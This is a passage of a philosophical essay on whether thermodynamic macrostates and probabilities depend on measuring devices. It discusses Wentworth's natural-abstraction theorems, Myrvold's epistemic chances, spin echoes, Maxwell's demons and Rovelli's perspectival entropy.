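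This procedure also captures any information that passes through the Telephone Theorem's layers. If a quantity can be computed from either of two layers that share no variables, then redrawing a variable in one layer leaves the other unchanged, and the new value must be consistent with that other layer. The quantity is therefore preserved, whichever direction the layers run in. A single summary can include both the cartoon stored throughout the beam from one of Filan's antennas and the heart rates stored throughout the beam from the other.

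The mathematics is less secure than the original theorem's. Chan and colleagues report that Wentworth told them the proof sketch for the post's first theorem is incorrect and that the theorem may be false. That theorem was meant to support the claim that a single summary works for every sequence of blankets. Chan and colleagues offer another argument for the claim but have not turned it into a proof.

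The result also depends on how many times we redraw. Suppose 10,000 independent measurements of a stick each have a typical error of σ, and each round redraws first the stick's length and then all the measurements. After 100 rounds the length has drifted by about 0.14σ, so it is nearly conserved. After a million rounds it has drifted by about 14σ, and a single measurement of the original stick, with its error of σ, would be a far better guide to the original length. Wentworth notes that the result depends on whether we let the number of variables or the number of rounds grow first.

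The result also depends on how we divide the system into variables. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of some point. If we record their two positions, the side survives redrawing because it appears in both variables. If we instead record their centre of mass and the distance between them, the side appears only once, so redrawing destroys it. Both descriptions are common in physics. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so we shouldn't use variables that mix distant patches of space. One of his critics doubted that this rules out the centre of mass, which physicists consider a reasonable variable.

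Wentworth's reply keeps minds out of the choice of variables, because locality is a fact about physical interactions. But some devices respond directly to the kind of mixture he excludes. For example, whether a seesaw tips left or right depends on the centre of mass of everything on it. Locality may favour some variables in general, but which ones a device registers still depends on the device.

### Finite distances and later versions

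In 2023 Wentworth proved an exact result for finite distances, the Lightcone Theorem. If each redrawn variable depends only on its immediate neighbours, an influence can travel at most T steps in T rounds. Regions at least 2T steps apart are therefore exactly independent once we know the starting state. One commenter objected that this lets us discard only information that could never have mattered. Wentworth answered that the redrawing itself discards much more, but how to summarise what remains was still an open problem. Whoever applies the theorem also has to choose T, and therefore the scale.

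The appendix by Chan and colleagues sketches another version that doesn't need layers or distance. It starts with a target variable Y and removes the other variables one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed the entropy of Y. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 other variables, then at some stage removing any one of the remaining variables loses at most 0.01 bits. Any information they still carry about Y is therefore almost entirely redundant. This works for finite systems, but the remaining information could be zero, and something has to pick the target first.

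Recent work relies even less on distance. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists newer projects on natural latents, condensation and factored space models. Natural latents, which Wentworth developed with David Lorell, still require redundancy but don't require the parts of a system to be far apart.

### What if nothing is ever lost?

All these results depend on information being lost. If the laws are deterministic and invertible, a complete snapshot of a closed system determines every earlier one. I(M₀; Mₙ) then stays at the full entropy of M₀, and f determines the exact starting microstate. The Telephone Theorem still holds in such a world, but the conserved information includes every detail of the gas's molecules, not just the gas's energy.

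*The Telephone Theorem* appeals to quantum uncertainty, which chaos amplifies. In the AXRP interview, Filan objects that under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he accepts, different initial states always lead to different later states. Wentworth grants that many chaotic systems have this property too. He says the information is instead lost in "the function from the state of the system to your observations". A ruler can't show whether a billiard ball is a nanometre to the left, and a human body has far too few atoms to encode the state of everything else.

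These physical limits don't depend on anyone's beliefs. But mapping many microstates to the same reading is what a measurement channel does. So in an invertible world, distance can't replace the measuring device, because no information is lost until a device with limited precision takes a reading.

Whether information lasts can depend on the measuring device, even when the dynamics are the same. Suppose each of 100 places in a ring holds a 0 or a 1 chosen by a fair coin, and the whole pattern moves round by one place at every step. A complete snapshot always contains all 100 bits. A device that reads ten neighbouring places shares 9 bits with its first reading after one step and none after ten. A second device counts all the 1s in the ring, and its reading has an entropy of about 4.4 bits and never changes.

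The first step of the theorem's proof also fails for the first device. After 91 steps the original pattern starts to re-enter the ten places the device reads, and by step 100 the device has recovered all 10 bits. Information can return because those ten places are not a Markov blanket between the ring's past and its future, as the rest of the pattern travels round the ring outside them. One remedy is to give the device a memory, as Shalizi and Moore's causal states require, but 91 consecutive readings reveal the entire ring, so again no information is lost.

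Assuming noise instead of limited precision leads to a similar conclusion. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss over distance to "influences from other variables that we aren't tracking". If the laws are invertible, those variables still exist, and someone who knew them could subtract the noise. They count as noise for a thermometer because it responds to the average motion of the air, not to each molecule.

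Distance still restricts what any device could do. Because physics is local, any distant receiver can register only what reaches it through the layers in between. If the laws of nature involve irreducible chance, some information will be lost to every receiver, and no receiver's partition can depend on it. Distance therefore limits the possible measurement channels but doesn't determine which one a device uses.

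The redundancy version has a related problem, which Lang raises in a comment under *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. Redrawing a variable requires probabilities for its new value. Lang thinks the universe probably has no actual randomness, so the probabilities seem to come from an observer's prior understanding of how the world works. The resulting abstractions would then depend on the observer too. Wentworth told another commenter there to picture the calculations in a "God's eye" model, inside which an embedded agent can usefully measure only the natural abstractions. The probabilities then don't belong to any particular agent, but this doesn't explain where they come from.

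## Where do the probabilities come from, if not from someone's ignorance?

A measurement channel sorts microstates into sets, but it doesn't determine how likely each set is. A boiler's safety valve has the same two macrostates, open and shut, whether the pressure is high half the time or one day in a thousand. The entropy of its state is 1 bit in the first case and about 0.01 bits in the second. Shalizi and Moore's causal states also depend on probabilities, because they group histories by the probabilities of future readings. So does the Telephone Theorem, because mutual information requires a joint distribution over two variables.

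If the laws of nature are deterministic, it is hard to see where such probabilities could exist in the physical world. The philosopher Karl Popper, quoted in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009), thought that a determinist could reasonably accept only a subjective reading of them. If he was right, the probabilities depend on minds even if the partition doesn't.

Ignorance alone can't account for the probabilities in statistical mechanics, as Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, shows with a coin. Someone who considers every possible bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2, as for a fair coin, but gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3 rather than the fair coin's 1/4. Repeated tosses can show which figure is better for a particular coin. Statistical mechanics makes testable predictions of this kind, and they succeed, so its probabilities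 must reflect more than a lack of knowledge.

### Billiards in a deterministic world

In the AXRP interview, Filan asks why anything inside a deterministic world would be uncertain about the rest of it. Wentworth adds chaos as a source of uncertainty, alongside the limited precision of rulers. On a billiard table, each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. If errors in position doubled too, an error of one nanometre would grow to 13 centimetres after 27 collisions.

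Filan replies that chaos ought to help. If the balls' later positions depend so sensitively on their earlier ones, the balls are in effect measuring their own initial state extremely well, and he asks why he isn't measuring it well too. Wentworth says that their later positions record only some very particular things about the initial state. In his example, the state is a single number, and we look only at its first ten binary digits. With each step, these ten depend on a digit further along in the starting number. By the hundredth step they depend on about a hundred digits, which is more than ten digits can record.

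Wentworth also describes how to measure what someone knows about the table. The person guesses where the balls are, someone else measures their positions to the nanometre, and the match between the guesses and the measurements gives the mutual information, provided the guesses are coherent enough to imply probabilities. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places and the guesser always picks the right group of 32, the guess carries 5 bits. If whoever sets up the table always puts the ball in the same group, the guess carries 0 bits, even though the guesser's eyesight is the same. The mutual information therefore depends on how often the ball is in each place, which the guesser's eyesight doesn't determine.

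Wentworth argues that a human body has too few atoms to encode everything else, unless everything else has some extremely simple structure. Filan asks whether the universe's low-entropy beginning would count as one. Wentworth says he doesn't know of such a beginning. I don't think it would defeat his argument, because a low-entropy macrostate still contains an enormous number of microstates. But his argument works only if many of those microstates were possible. Only one occurred, and if we treated it as the only possibility, there would be nothing to encode.

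The precision of the ruler, the growth of errors and the number of atoms are matters of physics. Together they establish that many starting states give the same reading and then lead to very different results. To conclude that a ball is as likely to end up in the left half of the table as in the right, we also need a prior, or something that can take its place.

Wentworth accepts that a prior remains in his account. In *Variables Don’t Represent The Physical World (And That’s OK)*, he imagines a farmer who weighs all 100 fish in a tank and models the weights as random draws from one distribution. The farmer still doesn't know that distribution's mean exactly. Wentworth treats temperature the same way, as a parameter of a model distribution, so someone who knew the exact energy of every molecule would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature. For a cubic centimetre of argon at ordinary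 pressure, the uncertainty would be about one part in six billion.

A commenter objects that only the actual molecules affect anything. Wentworth replies that the molecules' average energy summarizes all the information they carry about the temperature but is not itself the temperature. For a channel-relative macrostate, the commenter's point seems more important to me. A thermometer responds to the actual molecules, so the partition it makes doesn't require a model distribution, although the probabilities of its readings do.

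### What Shalizi and Moore assume

Shalizi and Moore start with a probability distribution over microstates, which needn't be a standard one or stay constant over time. They assume that it is legitimate to treat coarse readings statistically, and don't claim to have solved the problem of where the probabilities come from.

They don't accept Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule as the justification, partly because of a result Shun-ichi Amari published in 2001. They summarize it as showing that maximum-entropy distributions make variables depend on one another as little as possible. For example, two fair coins that land independently have a joint entropy of 2 bits. The entropy falls to 1.47 bits if they match nine times in ten, and to 1 bit if they always match. Any dependence between the coins allows a shorter description of the pair, so the entropy is highest when they are independent.

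Shalizi and Moore conclude that if real distributions evolve towards minimal dependence, this is a contingent fact about the dynamics and not a universal principle of inference. Jaynes's rule could still be a sensible way to form expectations, but the dynamics would have to explain why those expectations come true.

Shalizi and Moore look for the answer in ergodic theory, which studies how a system's motion spreads it over its possible states. They are most interested in results about projections, which keep a few numbers from a very complicated system, as a measurement channel does. Such projections can mix rapidly, which means they soon lose almost all trace of where they started. Shalizi and Moore also have to assume that the initial conditions of the world are "generic", which they call a philosophical assumption.

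### Doubling a number

A simple system shows how much the dynamics can do and why that assumption is still necessary. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1. At each step x doubles and loses its whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. This is called the doubling map, written x → 2x mod 1. In binary, it deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left, much as in Wentworth's example. Suppose a channel reads only the first binary digit, which is 0 if x is below one half and 1 otherwise.

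Let the starting value have probability density 2x, so that larger values are more likely. The chance that the first digit is 1 is the area under this density from ½ to 1, which is 0.75. Any value x can come from either x/2 or (x + 1)/2, and doubling stretches the probability near each of these over twice the width. The new density is therefore the average of the old density at those two points:

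ρ₁(x) = ½[x + (x + 1)] = x + ½.

After n steps, the density and the chance of reading a 1 are

ρₙ(x) = 1 + (2x − 1)/2ⁿ and P(1) = ½ + 1/(4 · 2ⁿ).

The chance falls from 0.75 to 0.625 after one step, 0.508 after five and 0.5002 after ten.

Treating all values of x² as equally likely also gives the density 2x. If we instead treat all values of x as equally likely, the chance starts at 0.5 and stays there. A rule of giving equal probabilities to cases we can't tell apart doesn't determine whether to apply it to x or to x². After ten steps the choice hardly matters, because the two answers differ by only 0.0002.

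Other smooth densities converge for the same reason. The first digit after n steps is digit n + 1 of the starting value. The starting values where that digit is 1 form thin strips, which alternate with equally thin strips where it is 0. At n = 10, each strip is 1/2,048 wide. A density that barely changes from one strip to the next gives both sets almost the same probability. If V is the sum of the density's rises and falls between 0 and 1, the chance of a 1 differs from one half by at most V/(4 · 2ⁿ). For the density 2x, V is 2. If V is a thousand times larger, the same bound takes only about ten more steps.

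Concentrated distributions take longer to converge. If someone knows the first fifty digits of x, the first fifty readings are certain, however the probability is spread over the remaining digits. Some distributions never converge to a 0.5 chance of reading a 1. If x is certainly 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, the readings alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If each digit of x is instead independently 1 with probability 0.9, the chance of reading a 1 is 0.9 at every step. No single value has a positive probability in this case, but the distribution still has no density, because all its probability lies on a set of values with a total length of zero. The dynamics alone therefore don't determine whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.9.

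The number of causal states also depends on the starting distribution, even when the system and channel are the same. If all values of x are equally likely, the readings behave like tosses of a fair coin, so every history gives the same forecast and there is only one causal state. With the density 2x, the chance that the next reading is 1 is 3/4 after a single 0 and 7/12 after a single 1. Under this density, no two histories of the same length give the same forecast, so the number of causal states grows without limit. Most of the differences soon become negligible, since after ten readings the forecasts exceed one half by an average of only 0.0002.

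### The roulette wheel

The general technique is called the method of arbitrary functions. Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré developed it in the late nineteenth century. Its standard example is a roulette wheel with equal sectors, alternately red and black. A slightly faster spin brings the next sector to the pointer, so the speeds that lead to red and to black form alternating strips, as in the doubling map.

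Myrvold considers a wheel without friction, whose starting position we know, and asks which colour is at the pointer after a time t. With n sectors,

|P(red) − ½| ≤ πV/(2nt),

where V again adds up the rises and falls of the density, this time of the wheel's speed, including its rise from zero and its return to zero. Suppose the wheel has 36 sectors and the speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 radian per second. After ten seconds, the chance of red is within 0.0035 of one half. If the standard deviation is a hundred times smaller, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as long.

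The method of arbitrary functions seems to give the channel-relative view what it needs, since the dynamics and a coarse reading together produce a stable probability. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, objects that the method can't make a probability objective, because it needs a probability distribution over initial speeds and doesn't explain what that distribution represents. If that distribution describes someone's beliefs, the resulting probability does too. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, agrees that the method needs probabilities as input, and takes them from reasonable initial beliefs.

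De Canson also argues that dynamics play no special role. The same mathematics applies to an urn of numbered balls, where a fixed rule assigns each number a colour and nothing moves. And a probability that stays the same under small changes to the input is robust, but that doesn't make it more objective than one that changes. Both points seem right to me, but a roulette wheel's strips are thin because of how the wheel moves, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

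The input could also be physical. If it gives the frequencies of initial speeds over many spins, then, as de Canson grants, the method gives the frequencies of red and black. A motor could do the spinning with nobody present. But the frequencies depend on which spins we count. If we count only one spin, its actual speed has a frequency of 1 and every other speed has a frequency of 0, so the distribution is no longer smooth. The universe has only one beginning, so we have no other initial conditions to count.

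### Are most microstates enough?

Another approach tries to avoid probabilities by appealing to typicality. A property is typical if the microstates that lack it occupy only a tiny share of the total volume. Myrvold (2014), in a chapter also called *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, quotes a typicality argument that Sheldon Goldstein published in 2001. Goldstein argues that unless a gas starts in a "ridiculously special" microstate, only ridiculously special dynamics could keep it from reaching equilibrium reasonably quickly. The argument needs only a probability distribution that assigns tiny probabilities to the same sets of microstates that have tiny volumes, so the exact distribution doesn't matter.

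For the doubling map, this approach gives definite long-run frequencies, but they depend on how we measure sets of starting values. Measured by length, almost all starting values have equal long-run shares of 0s and 1s among their binary digits. But almost all have nine 1s for every 0 if we use the distribution that makes each digit 1 with probability 0.9. The map preserves both distributions, so we need some other reason to choose length as the standard for what counts as "most" microstates.

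Myrvold's main objection is that the argument works equally well backwards in time. Suppose we open a flask and find ice cubes in warm water. By volume, most microstates that fit this description lead to water at a uniform temperature, but most of them also came from water at a uniform temperature shortly before. Yet no one would conclude that the ice had just formed by chance. Systems far from equilibrium are also common, which is hard to reconcile with calling them atypical. Myrvold concludes that we can't tell from volume alone which states are probable.

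David Albert avoids the backwards inference by adding a Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a low-entropy macrostate. Microstates then have to be typical only among those compatible with that beginning. This removes the ice-cube problem, but Albert still relies on a uniform distribution over the remaining microstates.

### Myrvold's mixed account

In *Beyond Chance and Credence*, Myrvold keeps beliefs in the account but tries to show how little the result depends on them. In his 2012 paper, he starts with all the degrees of belief that a reasonable person could have about a system's initial state, given the available information, and considers what the actual dynamics turn each of them into. If the resulting probabilities for a measurement outcome all lie within a small tolerance ε of one value λ, then λ is the outcome's "epistemic chance".

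For the doubling map, let ε be 0.001 and suppose that every reasonable density has a V below 4. After ten steps, all these densities give a probability within 0.001 of one half for reading a 1, so the epistemic chance of reading a 1 is one half. This is true even if nobody knows the value, or if everyone believes a different one because they are mistaken about the dynamics. Experiments can correct such mistakes.

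The value of the probability comes from the dynamics, not from a rule of treating equal ranges as equally likely. Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, illustrate this with a device from Myrvold's book that moves a ball step by step along a line. One zone of the line is twice as big as another, but every point in the bigger zone moves into the smaller one at the next step. If the hand that places the ball shakes by just a nanometre, after 32 steps the ball is already more likely to be in the smaller zone.

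Myrvold's definition depends on measurement channels because it covers only measurements that people can feasibly make. Under invertible laws, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same proposition never shrinks. We can make the doubling map invertible by storing each deleted digit at the front of a second number. Any disagreement about the first digits of x then moves further along the second number but never disappears. A device that reads only the first digit of x can't detect it. If devices could read every digit of both numbers, people's beliefs would not converge.

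Handfield and Wilson, in *Chance and Context*, also reconcile chance with determinism by making chance relative to a body of evidence. They let chances based on finer evidence take precedence over those based on coarser evidence. A measurement channel could give such chances a physical basis by limiting how fine a system's evidence can be.

The restriction to feasible measurements also explains why the standard equilibrium distribution works so well even though it is literally wrong. Suppose an isolated gas of N molecules has expanded from the left half of its box. The equilibrium distribution gives a total probability of only 1/2ᴺ to the microstates the gas could have reached from there. Taken literally, this means the gas was almost certainly never confined to the left half. But the distribution gives nearly the same probabilities for future pressure readings as the correct one would. Myrvold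 treats it as a stand-in that is useful for calculating such readings.

Robertson and Franklin admire this account but think it explains too little. It explains why we should expect milk to mix with coffee, but not why the milk does mix. It also relies on the assumption that we have records of the past and none of the future, and some philosophers want physics to explain that too. Because the probabilities start out as beliefs, they would rather call the results "objectified credences".

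Someone who wants to do without beliefs could replace Myrvold's reasonable people with the physical processes that prepare systems. A motor's jitter spreads a wheel's initial speeds smoothly, whatever anyone believes. But the jitter has its own causes, and tracing them back eventually leads to the initial conditions of the universe. We then need something like Shalizi and Moore's assumption that those conditions were generic.

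That assumption is about the world, not anyone's mind, but it has to treat the beginnings and ends of processes differently. After a gas has expanded from one half of its box, reversing all its molecules' velocities would send them back into that half. As a starting point for the reversed motion, this state is extremely unusual. Neither the channel nor the dynamics explains why such states occur at the ends of processes and not at their beginnings.

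## Which interactions count as ones a system can have?

If macrostates depend on interactions, it matters whether we count only the interactions a system has or also those it could have. "Could" may mean possible with present technology or only permitted by the laws of physics. The choice can change a gas's macrostates and its entropy.

The philosopher David Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, uses the example of chlorine, whose two common isotopes, ³⁵Cl and ³⁷Cl, can replace Jaynes's two kinds of argon. Suppose each isotope fills half of a box at the same temperature and pressure, and the box's only moving part is a steel piston. Removing the wall between the isotopes doesn't change the entropy if we count only existing couplings, but raises it by one bit per molecule if we also count a membrane that engineers could make to separate them.

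If we count every coupling that physical law allows, including devices that steer each molecule separately, every microstate gets its own cell. Mixing again leaves the entropy unchanged, this time because invertible laws preserve fine-grained entropy. A good enough device could unmix the gases without any net work.

Each reading has a drawback. If only existing couplings count, macrostates appear and disappear as people connect and disconnect instruments. If technology sets the limit, macrostates depend partly on what engineers know, although that knowledge matters only through the devices it lets them build. If physical law sets the limit, macrostates no longer leave out any detail.

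### The spin echo

In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn showed that order can be invisible to one measurement and still be easy to recover. His samples were liquids containing hydrogen, whose nuclei act as tiny magnets called spins. Lavis (2004), in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, describes a simplified version:

1. All the spins start out pointing in the same direction, so the sample is strongly magnetized.
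2. A magnetic field makes them rotate. Its strength varies slightly across the sample, so some spins rotate faster than others. They fan out until they point in all directions, and the net magnetization falls almost to zero.
3. After a time τ, a magnetic pulse flips every spin about the starting direction, taking a spin at angle θ to 360° − θ.
4. The spins keep rotating at their old speeds. After another τ they all point in the starting direction again, and the magnetization returns.

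Suppose one spin turns 10 degrees a second and another turns 7. After ten seconds they are at 100 and 70 degrees. The pulse moves them to 260 and 290, so the faster spin is now 30 degrees behind instead of 30 ahead. Ten seconds later both reach 360.

A coil that registers only net magnetization reads zero both for a sample whose spins have just fanned out and for one whose spins point in random directions. If experimenters apply the pulse, wait and then read the same coil, the first sample gives a strong signal and the second gives none. In the terms used for Shalizi and Moore, the coil alone supplies a function f of the microstate x. The pulse, the wait and the coil together supply f(T(R(x))), where R is the flip and T is the motion over the time τ, and this function partitions the same microstates differently. The pulse acts on all the spins at once, so nobody has to measure or control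 any single spin.

Before Hahn, nobody knew how to make hydrogen spins realign after they had drifted out of phase. If macrostates depend on what technology allows, the macrostates of hydrogen spins changed around 1950, even though the spins behaved as they had before.

### What did the echo refute?

Lavis reports that the physicist J. M. Blatt used the echo in 1959 to argue against coarse-graining. Blatt thought coarse-graining depended on the claim that fine-grained measurements cannot be made in practice, and the echo seemed to disprove this.

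Ridderbos and Redhead extended this criticism in 1998. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, they argued that the coarse-grained entropy is still at its maximum when the echo occurs, which makes the echo look like a miracle and a violation of the second law. They were sure it did not violate the law, so they concluded that coarse-graining was the mistake. They favoured an account in which a system approaches equilibrium because its surroundings disturb it.

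Lavis replies that Ridderbos and Redhead applied coarse-graining in the wrong way. In the earlier example with eight microstates, one permutation raised the observational entropy from 2 bits to 3, and its reverse would bring it back to 2. Following the exact distribution and coarse-graining it afresh at each step gives 2, 3 and then 2 bits. But replacing the distribution at the middle step with an even spread over all eight microstates discards the information needed to predict the return, so the calculated entropy stays at 3 bits. Lavis says that Ridderbos and Redhead's miracle comes from this second procedure. In a simulation of 500 spins that used the first procedure, the magnetization returned and the coarse-grained entropy fell again after the flip.

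Lavis also found that small changes to the spins' speeds after the flip prevented the echo. From most microstates with zero magnetization, the spins don't line up again within any reasonable time. The easiest way to find a microstate from which they do is to start with aligned spins, let them fan out and then flip them. He therefore sees the echo as compatible with a second law that makes falling entropy very improbable, but not with one that forbids it.

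In *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, the physicist Jean Jeener (2023) objects to calling the spins disordered at all. Each spin's angle still depends on the magnetic field at its location, and this relation explains the echo. In *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*, Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010) include this relation in their macrostates, which describe the molecules' positions and motion as well as their spins. With these macrostates, entropy stays constant as the spins fan out, rises only through dissipation, and never falls during the echo.

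These entropies are different quantities. Anastopoulos and Savvidou's finer macrostates suit an experimenter who can apply the pulse, while macrostates based on magnetization alone suit one who has only the coil. Blatt's argument works against justifying coarse-graining by saying that finer measurements are impossible, but not against the claim that a given device makes only certain distinctions.

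### Relative to the available means

Maxwell connected thermodynamics with what someone can do. He wrote in 1878 that heat is energy we can't take hold of and direct as we please. He argued that energy seems to become unavailable only to a being that can control some of its forms and not others. Because this argument concerns abilities, Myrvold calls Maxwell's view means-relative, although Maxwell's remark that the confusion of molecular motion exists "only in relation to the mind which perceives them" sounds belief-relative. Myrvold counts entropy, as well as heat and work, among the things that depend on an agent's physical means, and the agent needn't be human.

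Robertson and Prunkl consider whether thermodynamics is subjective. They distinguish what physics allows from what is practical. An old car, for example, can't reach 200 miles an hour, although no law of physics prevents it. Maxwell thought we could violate the second law by sorting molecules one by one if only we were less clumsy. If he was right, the law depends on technology, which changes faster than human nature. Robertson and Prunkl reply that people can now manipulate single molecules, but the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed.

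They also reject the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a quantity is less objective if it varies between perspectives. They call such quantities less fundamental but no less objective, because everyone can agree on the value once the perspective is specified. Everyone agrees on the train passenger's velocity in a given frame, and everyone can agree on the entropy of mixing relative to a laboratory that has the chlorine membrane. This answers the charge of subjectivity but leaves open which set of means we should specify.

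Information about the two kinds of argon was useless without Whifnium. Wallace argues that control can also be useless without information. In his example, Bob has membranes that separate the isotopes but doesn't know which isotope is in which half of the box, so he can extract no more work than someone with ordinary equipment. That conclusion follows from a coarse-graining that ignores correlations between the two halves, but Bob could extract more work with real membranes. He could install one that stops only ³⁷Cl and connect it so that movement in either direction lifts a weight. With half a mole of each isotope at 300 kelvin, he would get up to about 860 joules whichever side the ³⁷Cl was on. The information he lacks is a single bit, which corresponds to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work at that temperature.

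Weinstein (2003), in *Objectivity, Information, and Maxwell's Demon*, states the second law much as Jaynes did, relative to the variables that someone can manipulate, and asks how far the list of variables can grow. His example is nitrobenzene, a liquid whose molecules respond to an electric field. An experimenter who can apply a field can control polarization as well as temperature and volume, and applying different fields to different parts of the sample would add more variables. Weinstein sees no limit to this process except at very small scales, where the polarization of a single molecule fluctuates too much to have a stable value. So even if our control keeps improving, thermodynamic variables will not specify a complete microstate.

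### Two second laws

Wallace distinguishes a second law about entropy from a second law about engines. The entropy law is relative to a coarse-graining. If none of the operations in a set depends on the details that the coarse-graining leaves out, none of them can lower the coarse-grained entropy. An agent with finer control can break this law. Wallace calls such an agent a "demon of the first kind", after Maxwell's imaginary demon. Wallace's examples include people who can separate chlorine isotopes and experimenters who produce spin echoes.

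Under the engine law, no process that can be repeated indefinitely can turn heat from a single source at uniform temperature entirely into work, or move heat from a cold body to a hotter one without using energy. Wallace argues that this law holds even for agents who can carry out any operation that the laws of motion allow. A "demon of the second kind", which could break the law, could power the electrical grid with heat from the air.

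The reason is that the laws of motion are reversible. The molecule from the discussion of Jaynes has 0, 1 or 2 units of energy with probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, so its average energy is half a unit. Suppose an agent can permute the three levels. Exchanging the lowest two raises the average to 0.85, and every other rearrangement raises it too, because the more probable levels already have less energy. To lower the average, the agent would have to send two levels to the same level, and reversible laws don't allow that.

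The agent could instead measure the molecule and then bring it down to zero from whatever level it was in. This extracts half a unit on average, but a memory now holds the record of the level and the 1.30 bits of entropy that the molecule had before. Wallace shows that using a blank memory this way is no better than running an ordinary heat engine between the system and a body at absolute zero. Once the memory is full, the agent has to do work to erase it.

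The engine law doesn't depend on how finely the agent can act, so it doesn't depend on a choice of channel. It does depend on probabilities, because an agent who knew that the molecule was in its highest level could extract both units without using a memory. Where those probabilities come from remains an open question. Wallace assumes that all anyone knows about a heat source is that it has reached equilibrium. He says this may reflect the limits of an agent's knowledge, or entanglement between the source and its surroundings. He thinks the probabilities of statistical mechanics can be read as objective, but that thermodynamics can't entirely avoid describing an agent's information, because its agents act on what they know.

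### Work from a difference that no device registers

Quantum mechanics complicates the idea that we can work out a device's macrostates by listing what it responds to. For a given laboratory, Jaynes's two kinds of argon are either the same or different, but two quantum gases can be partly distinguishable. According to *Colloquium* (2026), a review of quantum information processing with identical particles, the entropy of mixing varies continuously from zero for identical gases to one bit per particle for perfectly distinguishable ones. If a particle of one gas has a 50% chance of passing a test for the other, mixing adds about 0.60 bits per particle.

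In *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (2020), Yadin, Morris and Adesso consider two gases that differ only in a property they call spin. An "informed" observer has devices that respond to spin and position, while an "ignorant" observer's devices respond only to position. Classically, the ignorant observer can get almost no work from mixing the gases, but in quantum mechanics, if the gas is thin enough and has many particles, the ignorant observer can get nearly as much as the informed one.

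For n particles on each side, the informed observer's entropy of mixing is 2n bits. The ignorant observer's is only about ½ ln n + 0.6 nats lower. With a thousand particles on each side, the informed observer can exploit 2,000 bits and the ignorant one about 1,994. A classical observer who couldn't distinguish the gases could exploit about 6 bits.

This is because identical quantum particles share a joint state that must either stay the same or change sign when two of them change places, depending on the type of particle. Swapping two particles swaps both their positions and their spins, so the symmetry of the spins determines the symmetry of the positions. With one particle of each gas, the positions are equally likely to be symmetric or antisymmetric.

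A beam splitter, which sends each particle partly one way and partly the other, can separate symmetric from antisymmetric position states without responding to spin. The two particles come out on the same side if their joint position state is symmetric, and on opposite sides if it is antisymmetric. The ignorant observer gets no more work from a thin gas of two different particles than from one of two identical particles. But the number of distinguishable arrangements grows quickly with the number of particles.

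Yadin and colleagues define both observers by what their devices can access, so "ignorance" here is a limit on channels, not beliefs. Whether the ignorant observer's macrostates are fine or coarse depends on whether "can" means allowed by physical law or available in a laboratory. Someone who only counts the particles at each position can't distinguish the quantum arrangements and gets the classical result. Extracting the full amount of work requires a coupling to complicated entangled states of many particles. Physical law allows this coupling, but Yadin and colleagues say that building it may be as hard as building a universal quantum computer.

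### Is every partition some system's macrostates?

If any partition could come from some possible interaction, it may seem empty to say that macrostates depend on interactions. A model by Rovelli illustrates this worry. N large balls move in a box, and for every subset of them there is a small ball attracted only to the members of that subset, towards their centre of mass. The subset's average position is then a macroscopic variable for that small ball. With 100 large balls there are about 10³⁰ small ones, each with its own macrostates.

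Even this model produces only a tiny share of the possible partitions. If there are three large balls and we record only whether each is on the left or the right, there are eight microstates, which we can partition in 4,140 ways. Apart from the trivial partition, the small balls register only seven of these. To get all the others, we would need couplings to arbitrary functions of the microstate.

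If we allow every conceivable coupling, the charge of triviality is right that knowing a partition is some possible system's set of macrostates tells us almost nothing. But which partition a particular thermometer makes is still a definite fact. Similarly, a train has almost every speed below that of light relative to some possible observer, but its speed along the track is still just as informative. The channel-relative view has content when we specify a device, but it can't explain on its own why so many actual devices respond to energy and pressure instead of stranger quantities.

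Rovelli also uses the model to show that, in the same history, entropy can rise for one small ball and fall for another. Suppose 50 of the 100 balls start on the right, and we colour them yellow. Only one left-right arrangement puts them all on the right, so their entropy starts at zero. Once they have spread evenly, it is about 47 bits. Now take the same motion, but colour red the balls that end on the left. Their entropy is zero at the end and was higher before. Entropy therefore rises for the small ball that follows the yellow balls and falls for the one that follows the red balls.

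He conjectures that any sufficiently complex system contains some subsystem whose couplings make entropy rise in one direction of time. The universe's low entropy in the past might then be due to how we are coupled to it rather than to an unusual microstate. We would belong to such a subsystem because life, memory and knowledge need rising entropy.

David Albert objected that nature has only a few fundamental interactions, while the small balls in Rovelli's example respond to arbitrary subsets. Rovelli answers that a few interactions can provide innumerable channels. Human eyes use only electromagnetism, but they detect just three variables out of a practically unlimited variety of light waves, and a radio can tune in to a single band.

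This is a good answer to the claim that there are few channels, but not to the claim that the small balls' channels are unrealistic. An eye or a radio selects light by its frequency, a present property of the light, whereas "yellow" only means that a ball started in a certain place. Unless starting there left a physical mark on the ball, no known force could attract something to the yellow balls alone. Rovelli's model avoids the problem by giving each small ball its own force law.

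The physicist Jim Hartle raised a related worry that our interactions pick up averages of conserved quantities over regions of space and time, which may not be varied enough for Rovelli's mechanism. Rovelli replies that such averages carry a great deal of information, as our eyesight shows. This establishes that there are many such averages, but not that some would have low entropy at one end of a typical history. Another physicist, Bob Wald, expected the entropy to reach its maximum almost immediately and then only fluctuate. Rovelli answers that the visible universe takes far longer than its present age to reach equilibrium.

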